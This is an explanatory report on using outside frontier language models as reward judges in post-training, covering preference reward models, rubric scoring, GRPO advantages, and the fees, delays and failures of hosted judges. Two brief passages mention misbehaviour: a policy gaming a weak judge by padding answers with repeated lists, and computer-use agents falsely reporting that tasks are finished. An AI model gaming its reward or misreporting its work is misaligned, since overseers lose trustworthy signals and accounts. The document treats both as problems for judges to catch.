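# Frontier language models as outside judges in reward modelling: dependence, cost and control

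## What does it mean to use one language model to reward another?

Developers who train a language model often have a second language model grade its answers, and they use the grades as the reward that the first model is trained to increase. The second model is usually the stronger of the two. In many projects it is also an outside judge, meaning that another company owns it, charges for each call, and keeps its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on the company's own servers. Developers often choose a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, as the outside judge because they hope its grades will be more accurate, but a less capable model can also fill the role.

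### Rewards in post-training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, makes the model fluent and knowledgeable, but the model does not reliably answer a question and then stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained. When asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

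Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it to imitate example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it generates to a training prompt is called a rollout.

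The judge's score is the reward, normally a single number for a whole answer, however long. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the environment, and the designer takes it as given. For example, a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F earns a point whenever the room is close to that temperature. The environment supplies no such reward for an essay, so the developer has to build one. Lambert points out that this gives the developer far more control over the result but makes the system more complicated. A developer who uses an outside judge gives up some of that control.

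A short program can sometimes do the scoring, by comparing the policy's answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer or by running the policy's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, but it is of little use for medical advice or a letter of complaint, where many answers are good and such a program can't identify them.

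### Reward models fitted to preferences

The older solution for such tasks is to learn the reward from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that preceded ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for this. The developer then adds a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number per answer, and trains the whole model on the recorded choices. The result is called a reward model, a term that covers any model whose score serves as the training signal for a policy.

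The usual fitting method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of answers A and B. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point adds about 0.31 to this loss and a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point adds about 1.31, so the mistakes weigh most.

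The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the method constrains relative rewards and does not require absolute ones. A score of 3 from a reward model trained this way is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

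The process gives the developer a standalone reward model, whose weights they can run, freeze and serve without asking anyone. The drawbacks come from the data. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, observe that preference-based reward models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that a preference label combines every dimension of quality into a single choice, so the developer cannot specify which dimension should count for more.

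### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that grades answers without being fitted for the task. The developer instead writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer and instructions on what to look for. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The study's purpose was to compare finished chatbots, but other developers soon used the same technique in training.

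A judge differs from a fitted reward model mainly in where its standard of quality is stored. A fitted model learns the standard from thousands of comparisons and stores it in its weights, so a developer who revises the standard has to collect new comparisons. With a judge, part of the standard is in the prompt, which the developer can read and edit in a minute. The rest comes from the judge's training, and the customer of an outside judge can neither inspect nor change it.

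Reward models also differ in their output. Liu and colleagues distinguish discriminative reward models, which map an answer straight to a number, from generative reward models, which write a critique first and derive the reward from it. A prompted judge that writes an explanation before scoring is generative, and so are models that developers train specially for grading.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer. Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 16 rollouts make 120 pairs, and the order of presentation can sway the judge's choice. In a deliberately hard test with two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped positions in only 65% of cases. Pointwise scoring needs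 one call per answer and no swapping, but it can miss subtle differences between answers, and its scores are more likely than pairwise choices to shift when the judge model changes.

Either form can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

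A judge can provide a graded score instead of a single choice. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calculated such scores from the probabilities that the judge assigned to its possible replies. For a pair of answers, this gave a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4, averaged over both orders of presentation. For a single answer, the judge was asked for a score from 1 to 10, and the result was the probability-weighted mean, so a judge that split its probability between 7 and 8 could produce a score of 7.4. The method works only if the developer can see those probabilities.

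### Rubrics, criteria and verdicts

A rubric lets the developer decide beforehand what matters in an output, whereas a bare request for a mark out of ten leaves that decision to the judge. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. The criteria should be independent of one another and possible to check separately. Some rubrics use a graded score for each dimension, such as clarity or accuracy. The strictest reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question, and these dominate the work on training.

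Lambert prints one for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include that the answer names exactly five artefacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that each has a brief account of its historical significance. The judge's decision on one criterion is a verdict. Write v = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and v = 0 if it does not, and let w be the criterion's weight. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, define the rubric score over K criteria as

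score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

that is, the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the three museum criteria above make up the whole rubric and weigh 5, 3 and 2. An answer that names five artefacts and explains their significance, but takes two of them from Egypt, meets the first and third criteria. It scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

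Gunjal and colleagues use the same formula and show that a verifiable reward is a special case of it, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program in place of the judge. They also tested what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional" instead of numerical weights, and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version gave their best results overall, but because the judge combines the criteria itself, the developer can no longer check how much each one counted. They describe the explicit weighted sum as easier to interpret and control, though brittle and hard to tune.

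### From scores to updates

A training algorithm uses the judge's scores to update the policy. Work on rubrics often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice relied on an algorithm that trained another large model alongside the policy to estimate how well the policy's answers would score. GRPO doesn't need that model because it compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

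For each prompt, the policy generates a group of rollouts, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. A reward model or judge scores each rollout. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the rollout's advantage. It then raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable.

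Four answers to the museum prompt might come out as follows. Their mean score is 0.6 and their standard deviation about 0.29.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five artefacts; significance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | All three | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| 3 | Five artefacts | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| 4 | Significance | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

Training pushes the policy away from rollout 3, even though it meets the most important criterion, because the other rollouts scored higher on average. Advantages depend on how each answer scores relative to its group, so they would not change if the judge marked all four answers 0.1 too low. A group in which every answer ties gives no training signal.

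An error on one answer does more harm. Suppose the judge miscounts the artefacts in rollout 2 and withholds the five points. That rollout's score falls to 0.5 and the group's mean to 0.475. Rollout 1 now has the highest advantage, at about 1.26. The advantage of rollout 3, which the judge scored correctly, rises from −0.34 to 0.14, so training reinforces an answer it would otherwise have discouraged.

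Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in score count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.61, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.56 yield the same four advantages as the scores in the table, although the gaps are a tenth of the size and might be only grading noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, but it gives less weight to prompts on which only a rare rollout succeeds, which are often the hardest and most instructive.

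### Three jobs for an outside model

An outside model can write the rubric, label data once before training, or grade every rollout during training, and training depends on it in a different way in each case.

A model writes the rubrics before training, one for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. For each prompt, the model saw a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. Because the rubrics are text, the developer can read, correct and keep them, and use them with any judge. But the developer depends on the rubric writer's idea of a good answer, which measurably affects the trained policy. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, policies trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the writer had seen reference answers and 32.0%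 when it had not. Policies trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%.

Labelling also happens before training, but its product is harder to read. In what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a large model, the labeller, compares pairs of answers, and a smaller reward model learns from its choices. They describe this step as a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Once the labels exist, training needs no further calls to the labeller, but the reward model's weights now encode the labeller's preferences and errors. The reward model also becomes stale, because it learned from answers that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's answers look less like those as the policy changes. Correcting this requires a new round of labels from the labeller.

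If the model grades every rollout, there is no separate reward model to go stale. Lee and colleagues tried this under the name direct RLAIF. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with a labeller of the same size in both cases. This result covers a single task with models from 2023, and the judge was not an outside model, since the researchers worked at Google and used Google's PaLM 2 models throughout. With an outside judge, live grading makes the training run depend on the provider throughout. For each prompt, grading sixteen rollouts against a ten-criterion rubric takes 16 calls if the judge returns all its verdicts on a rollout together, and 160 if it grades each criterion separately. Rezaei and colleagues point out that slow replies, rate limits and failed calls delay the next update.

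One project can combine these jobs. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write the rubrics and gpt-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to grade responses against them. If OpenAI had withdrawn gpt-4o-mini halfway through a run, they would still have had the rubrics but would have needed another judge to apply them.

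## Why do so many pipelines ask a frontier model for the labels?

Developers ask language models for labels mainly because people are too slow and expensive to supply as many as training needs, and because programs can't score many important tasks. These reasons favour using a language model as the judge, but the evidence that it has to be one of the most capable models on the market is weaker than the popularity of frontier judges suggests.

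### What people and programs cannot supply

Training a policy on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of labels, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues noted in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Expert labels are even harder to get. For HealthBench, the medical benchmark that Gunjal and colleagues used, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues needed rubrics for about 40,000 prompts, which would have taken eight times as much expert work at the same rate. Chen and colleagues call expert-written rubrics prohibitively expensive and see this as the direct reason for the shift to model-written ones.

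Paying experts does not always get a developer a more reliable standard, either. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges on medical text. On HealthBench, agreement between the model judge and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between physicians was similar, at 0.57 to 0.73, so a second physician might well dispute a grade the developer has paid for.

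Programs are cheaper than either, and developers generally prefer them where they work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment among the areas with no exact checker. *Thomson* (2026), an industrial training report, describes using programmatic rewards wherever a program could determine the outcome, and LLM judges for qualities such as clarity, the relevance of each sentence and adherence to a reasoning rubric. The developers still relied on subject-matter experts to establish whether each judge was rewarding the right thing.

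The last reason is that developers can quickly change what they are training for. Bai and colleagues wanted to do this without collecting new human labels each time. Their method made it possible for harmlessness, where a model supplied all the labels, but changing a principle still meant generating new labels with the model and retraining the reward model. A developer whose judge grades rollouts during training only has to edit the judge's prompt.

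### How AI labels became normal

The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023, with models that are now several generations old. For Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. The policy produced two answers to a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, and a second model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

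Anthropic used its own models throughout, not an outside judge, but its results gave a reason to use stronger judges. On 438 test comparisons, larger models picked the better answer more often, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human preferences.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which gave outsiders a reason to use a model they did not own. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots to 80 questions, and collected about 3,000 votes. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The well-known figure of "over 80%" comes from this count. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%.

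Agreement also rose from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. That should worry anyone who uses the result to justify a training reward, because one policy's rollouts for the same prompt are often close in quality.

In 2023, developers had a good technical reason to choose the strongest judge available. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. A policy trained against either weaker judge could have raised its reward by repeating itself.

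Open-source developers then used GPT-4 to produce labels in bulk. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) observed that companies with closed models had widely adopted learning from preferences while open-source projects had barely used it, and attributed the difference to a lack of data. They gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 was shown all four answers together, to keep its standard constant. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. This produced over a million pieces of feedback and 340,025 pairs of answers, compared with 118,263 pairs in the largest human-labelled dataset in their comparison.

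Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on the result. Trained on GPT-4's labels alone, it picked the answer that people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Ziya, an earlier open reward model, scored 60.1%. Mixing in human-labelled data raised UltraRM's figure to 71.0%, so the human labels added something that GPT-4's did not. Anyone could download UltraRM and run it without calling OpenAI, although it had learned GPT-4's preferences in training.

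Researchers studying training methods had already begun to use LLM judges in place of people. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives the example of AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that simulated reinforcement learning from human feedback with an LLM judge providing the feedback.

### Rubrics as Rewards

UltraFeedback applied the same four criteria to every instruction. Gunjal and colleagues gave each prompt its own rubric, and their work has become the standard reference for training on rubrics. Although they worked at Scale AI, a company best known for selling human-labelled data, they had models write the rubrics because human-written ones for medicine and science were scarce and costly.

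One of the medical prompts shows how the work is divided. It describes a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150, because correcting the imbalance too quickly is dangerous. GPT-4o wrote seven criteria from this answer. The two labelled "essential" require the correct formula and the recommendation of about 150. An "important" criterion requires an explanation of why the first dose is only partial, and a "pitfall" criterion covers failure to mention the risk of overcorrection.

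A judge needs little medical knowledge to check whether an answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, because the expertise is already in the rubric, and much of it came from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues intended this, and instructed the rubric writer to produce criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up.

The judge, gpt-4o-mini, then applied the rubrics either explicitly, with its verdicts combined in a weighted sum, or implicitly, with one overall rating. The explicit weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Each training run lasted 300 steps.

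For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with the same judge but no rubric. In Direct-Likert, named after the rating scales used in surveys, gpt-4o-mini saw only the prompt and the answer and rated the answer from 1 to 10. In Reference-Likert, it also saw the reference answer. Another condition applied four generic criteria, such as concision and factual accuracy, to every prompt, and did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

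In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method beat direct rating by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scale AI published an older figure of 28% for HealthBench, where the score rose from 0.249 to 0.319, or seven points out of 100.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the rubric itself. Rubrics had a small advantage over Reference-Likert in the main experiments. In a further test with training prompts from HealthBench, the policy scored 23.9% when trained with direct rating, 31.7% with rating against a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics written from reference answers. Just showing the judge a reference answer therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

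The main HealthBench evaluation used gpt-4o-mini as the grader, the same model that had supplied the rewards. Every policy in the comparison with direct rating had trained under that judge, so none had a special advantage, but the scores may overstate how much better another reader would find the answers. The physicians' criteria limit that risk. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids it because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

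Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics help weak judges most. They took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved, had OpenAI's o3 write a deliberately worse version of each, and asked judges of various sizes to score both. Having the rubric made every judge more likely to score the approved answer higher, and the smallest judges improved most. The researchers then trained policies under four different judges, with these results:

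| Judge during training | Policy score, with rubrics | Policy score, direct rating | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained the most from a rubric, and with one it trained a better policy than GPT-4o-mini did without one. But the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing and scored lower than the model half its size, which suggests that differences of a point or so in this table could be due to chance.

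### Which jobs go to frontier models in 2026

Jiang, Dong and colleagues, in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), describe prompting frontier models for both rubrics and judgments as "a common solution" and cite four earlier works that do it. They had some interest in stressing how common it is because they were proposing an alternative, but surveys of the field describe it similarly.

According to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026), the most basic way to make rubrics is to have a strong model write the whole set from one prompt. Developers who train a reward model to reason from rubrics also mostly start with examples written by a stronger teacher model. Practice is more mixed for grading rollouts, where the survey describes the usual grader simply as a judge model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers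 often use either a proprietary model or a local one with at least 7 billion parameters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes training runs that used the open-weight models Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B as judges.

The number of calls probably explains the difference. A developer can reuse a prompt's rubric but has to grade new rollouts every time the prompt comes up in training. For example, in their work on medicine, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rubrics and the cheaper gpt-4o-mini apply them.

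It is harder to say how many projects use outside judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares 19 methods by where their criteria come from, how they combine scores and which training algorithm they use, but its table has no column for the judge. In Li and colleagues' healthcare review, 36 of the 49 studies used models from OpenAI's GPT family as judges, and 27 of those used no other family. Eight studies used Llama models, six used Claude models and four used Gemini models.

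These figures are good evidence of a habit, but they are weak evidence about training. The judge only evaluated finished systems in 37 of the studies, and it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning in just three. Some GPT-family judges, such as gpt-4o-mini, are also not frontier models.

Counting calls to frontier models would miss some of the dependence, because developers can inherit it from published data. Gunjal and colleagues released their rubrics, and others now train on them. Xie and colleagues used the science set, as did Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) in *Judging the Judges*. A developer who downloads that set and grades with a local model makes no calls to OpenAI, but still trains the policy on criteria that o3-mini generated.

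### Need or convenience?

Convenience may explain much of the reliance on frontier models. Two papers give reasons for using model judges that don't depend on the judge being the best available. Gunjal and colleagues say they used off-the-shelf judges "for accessibility and reproducibility", and add that specialised evaluators might do better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a way of choosing which pairs of answers are worth labelling, similarly says that using a large language model in place of human annotators makes experiments scalable and reproducible.

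Convenience is still a respectable reason. Gunjal and colleagues trained their policies on eight processors, and their hosted judge used none of them. A local judge would have taken memory from the policy or required a second machine and someone to keep it running. A small team may be able to run an experiment only because it can call a commercial model with a few lines of code. If the team has no plans to deploy the judge afterwards, it loses nothing by not having a standalone reward model.

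Rubric writing, where frontier models are most common, also gives some support to this reading. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without seeing reference answers, and trained a policy on each set. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, which scored 34.2%, while those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, produced one that scored 31.9%. That 2.3-point gap is smaller than the 3.5 points gained by giving o3-mini reference answers to work from. But somebody has to write the reference answers, and a developer who gets them from a stronger model still depends on that model.

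Later tests of cheaper judges gave mixed results. Xie and colleagues successfully trained a policy with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, although the rubrics it applied came from o3-mini. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, switching to a much cheaper judge lowered accuracy by about three points over the full set of cases. The gap was wider on the hard cases, where the best frontier judge was right 69.7% of the time and the best low-cost one 57.0%.

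In those hard cases, unlike in the bicarbonate question, an agent may report that it has finished a task when it has not. The judge has to work out from the record of the agent's actions whether the report is true, with no reference answer to check against. The case for a frontier judge is strongest on tasks like this, and weakest where a detailed rubric leaves the judge only to check whether a particular fact appears in the response.

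## What does outsourced judging cost?

Grading one and the same training run can cost less than $50 or more than $100,000 in fees, depending mainly on the judge. Five numbers determine the total:

fees = prompts × rollouts per prompt × passes over the data × calls per rollout × fee per call

The formula leaves out some real costs. Calls take time, some of them fail, and few projects need only one training run.

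### A worked bill

In their GRPO runs with a judge, Rezaei and colleagues generated 16 rollouts per prompt, made five passes over the data, and had the judge return all its verdicts on a rollout in one call. Each prompt therefore needed 16 × 5 × 1 = 80 calls, which comes to about 1.0 million calls for their 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for their 19,806 science prompts.

For the fifth number, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared what different judges charge for the same 120 judgments. The most expensive was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4.1 mini is an older, cheaper OpenAI model, and JEV is a decision model, a classifier-like system that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no text. At these September 2026 fees, the two runs would cost roughly:

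| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Medical run | Science run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.182 | $12,200 | $19,300 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.390 | $390 | $620 |
| JEV | $0.044 | $44 | $70 |

The totals give a rough idea of the cost, but a real bill could be much higher. The 120 judgments were mostly choices between two answers, and the judges gave a single verdict per call with no explanation. A judge uses far more tokens when it checks a long medical answer against a dozen criteria and gives a reason for each verdict.

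Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, priced that kind of work on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, checked one criterion per call and reasoned before each verdict. It used 11.6 calls and about 21,000 tokens per answer and cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers, so the medical run would cost about $133,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $99.70 per 1,000 answers under the same conditions. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, cost $0.45 per 1,000 when it checked up to three criteria per call and reasoned less. At that rate, the medical run would cost about $450.

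Most of that difference comes from the price per token. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, so each token cost roughly 76 times as much. Plesner and colleagues could afford to use the two frontier models only to evaluate finished policies, not to train them, so their experiments don't show whether a more expensive judge would have produced better policies.

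A model with a low price per token can still run up a high bill. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models that their vendors sell as fast and inexpensive. Grading 1,021 texts on about five criteria each cost $1.01 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $11.52 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's tokens cost three to four times as much as Luna's, and it produced four times as many, mostly reasoning. At Gemini's rate, the medical run would cost about $11,300, nearly as much as the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

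Cost also depends on how much material the judge reads, especially when it grades an agent that has worked on a computer for a long time. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares several grading systems built on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that a system that compared snapshots of the agent's environment cost 6.9 times as much as one that looked up only the evidence each criterion required. The more expensive system was also slightly less accurate.

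### One call per criterion or one per rubric

Having the judge grade a ten-criterion rubric one criterion at a time instead of all at once would increase the number of calls in a medical run like that of Rezaei and colleagues from 1 million to 10 million. The cost would rise much less than tenfold.

Rao and Callison-Burch graded the same texts both ways. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek figure partly reflects how a reseller routed and billed the requests, and would have been 1.56 at DeepSeek's own list prices.

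The main reason is that the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way, and output made up more than half the cost for all three models. A request that contains a whole rubric is also longer than a request about one criterion. Caching narrowed the gap further, because some providers store the opening text that many requests share and charge less for reading it again. OpenAI served about 80% of Luna's input from its cache in the runs with separate calls. Without that discount, separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much.

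The order of the prompt affects how much a developer saves through caching. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text to be graded, so the cache covered little beyond the fixed instructions, and they paid full price for the text on almost every call. Plesner and colleagues put the conversation before the criteria, so a provider with caching can reuse the conversation for each later criterion.

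Separate calls may be worth the money if they make verdicts more accurate. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found a large gain in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that an answer meets and its accuracy on criteria that the answer fails. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Judge | One call per criterion | One call per rubric |
|---|---|---|
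| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, without reasoning | 69.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.1 did better with separate calls and no reasoning than with a single call and reasoning, so a developer who can afford only one might do better to pay for separate calls.

But the way Pan and colleagues chose their test cases probably exaggerates the gap. They first had four judges read whole rubrics and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. They then gave the judges the remaining criteria one at a time, and labelled a criterion "easy" if the judges now agreed. So on every easy criterion, at least one judge had disagreed with the final label when reading the whole rubric, and none disagreed when judging the criterion alone. On ordinary criteria, where judges mostly agree from the start,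 judging the whole rubric in a single call should lose less accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch, who used human labels, found almost no overall loss of accuracy from using a single call. They compared the two methods for three judges on nine datasets. Of the 27 comparisons, the single call was clearly less accurate in two and clearly more accurate in two others. On HealthBench, each judge did about equally well with either method.

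The length of the material may explain part of the disagreement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on two kinds of work by AI agents, again with human labels. For research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, putting several criteria in one call made little difference to accuracy. For records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every judge became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

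This is awkward for developers who train coding agents, because long records are also where combined calls save the most. Judging a 49,000-token record in five separate calls sends about 247,000 tokens, unless the provider caches the record. The choice matters less for short answers, because combining the calls saves at most about half the fee and the loss of accuracy may be small.

### Delays, failures and repeated runs

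A GRPO update cannot run until the whole batch has been scored. Plesner and colleagues generated eight rollouts for each of 120 prompts, or 960 answers per update. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's median response time was 1.89 seconds. At that speed, grading 960 answers with one call after another would take about half an hour per update.

Developers avoid this by sending many calls at once, but the update still has to wait for the slowest reply. One GPT-6 Astra reply in twenty took longer than 3.86 seconds, so a batch of 960 would have about 48 replies that slow. Other services have much longer delays. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one reply in ten took more than two minutes when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded learners' essays against a whole rubric.

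Providers also limit how fast a customer can make calls. Perplexity, which serves a decision model called the Decider, allowed Rao and Callison-Burch ten requests per second. At that rate, a batch of 960 answers takes at least 96 seconds to grade, and the million calls of the medical run take about 28 hours. A faster model would not shorten these times, because the limit applies to the number of requests.

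A slow judge can slow training even when its weights are openly available. *JURY-RL* (2026), a study of training on mathematics without answer keys, describes an update that took about 100 seconds, excluding grading. Grading with Qwen2.5-72B added about 80 seconds, although it judged only one answer for each of 128 questions. Grading every rollout would have required several times as many judgments.

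Failed calls are rare but can corrupt the reward. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on 5 of the 1,021 whole-rubric requests that Rao and Callison-Burch sent, while the OpenAI and Google models failed on none. At that rate, a million calls would produce about 4,900 failures. In their earlier runs with separate calls, the grading software recorded three of DeepSeek's failed calls as "unmet" verdicts, which stayed in the results. Three verdicts out of 5,003 hardly affect an evaluation, but in training the same default would lower a rollout's reward because of a server fault. It would also change the other rollouts' advantages through the group average.

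Longer outages can end a run. Plesner and colleagues saw several providers' services go down during their work. Unstable services and high fees cut short some of their training runs, including runs with Grok 4.20, one of the more expensive judges they tried. They left the unfinished runs out of their comparisons, so the money spent on those runs produced no usable result.

Researchers usually need more than one training run, even when the first succeeds. Rezaei and colleagues trained four base models with GRPO in each of their two domains, which required about 10.3 million calls to their judge, gpt-4o-mini. At the fee Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra, the same experiments would have cost about $126,000. Most of the published results come from one run per setting, and running each setting three times to measure the effect of chance would have tripled the bill.

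### Paying once or paying throughout

Labelling data before training is much cheaper than grading rollouts during it, because the number of calls does not grow with the number of rollouts or training passes. If a developer generates one pair of answers for each of the 12,519 medical prompts and has GPT-6 Astra compare each pair in both orders, the labelling takes about 25,000 calls and costs about $305. Grading every rollout would cost $12,200, enough to label the data about 40 times.

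Training a reward model on the labels, running it and relabelling when it becomes outdated all add to the cost. But these costs are easier to plan for, and a provider's outage delays labelling without interrupting training.

Because the calls are few, a developer can afford to spend much more on each label. For *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) had models from several companies write and check 630 answer pairs for testing judges of very long videos. The set cost $352, including failed attempts, or about 56 cents a pair. That is roughly 46 times the fee for one GPT-6 Astra judgment, but the total is small, and other researchers can reuse the pairs without paying for them again. Human checks of a sample cost about $4.70 a pair.

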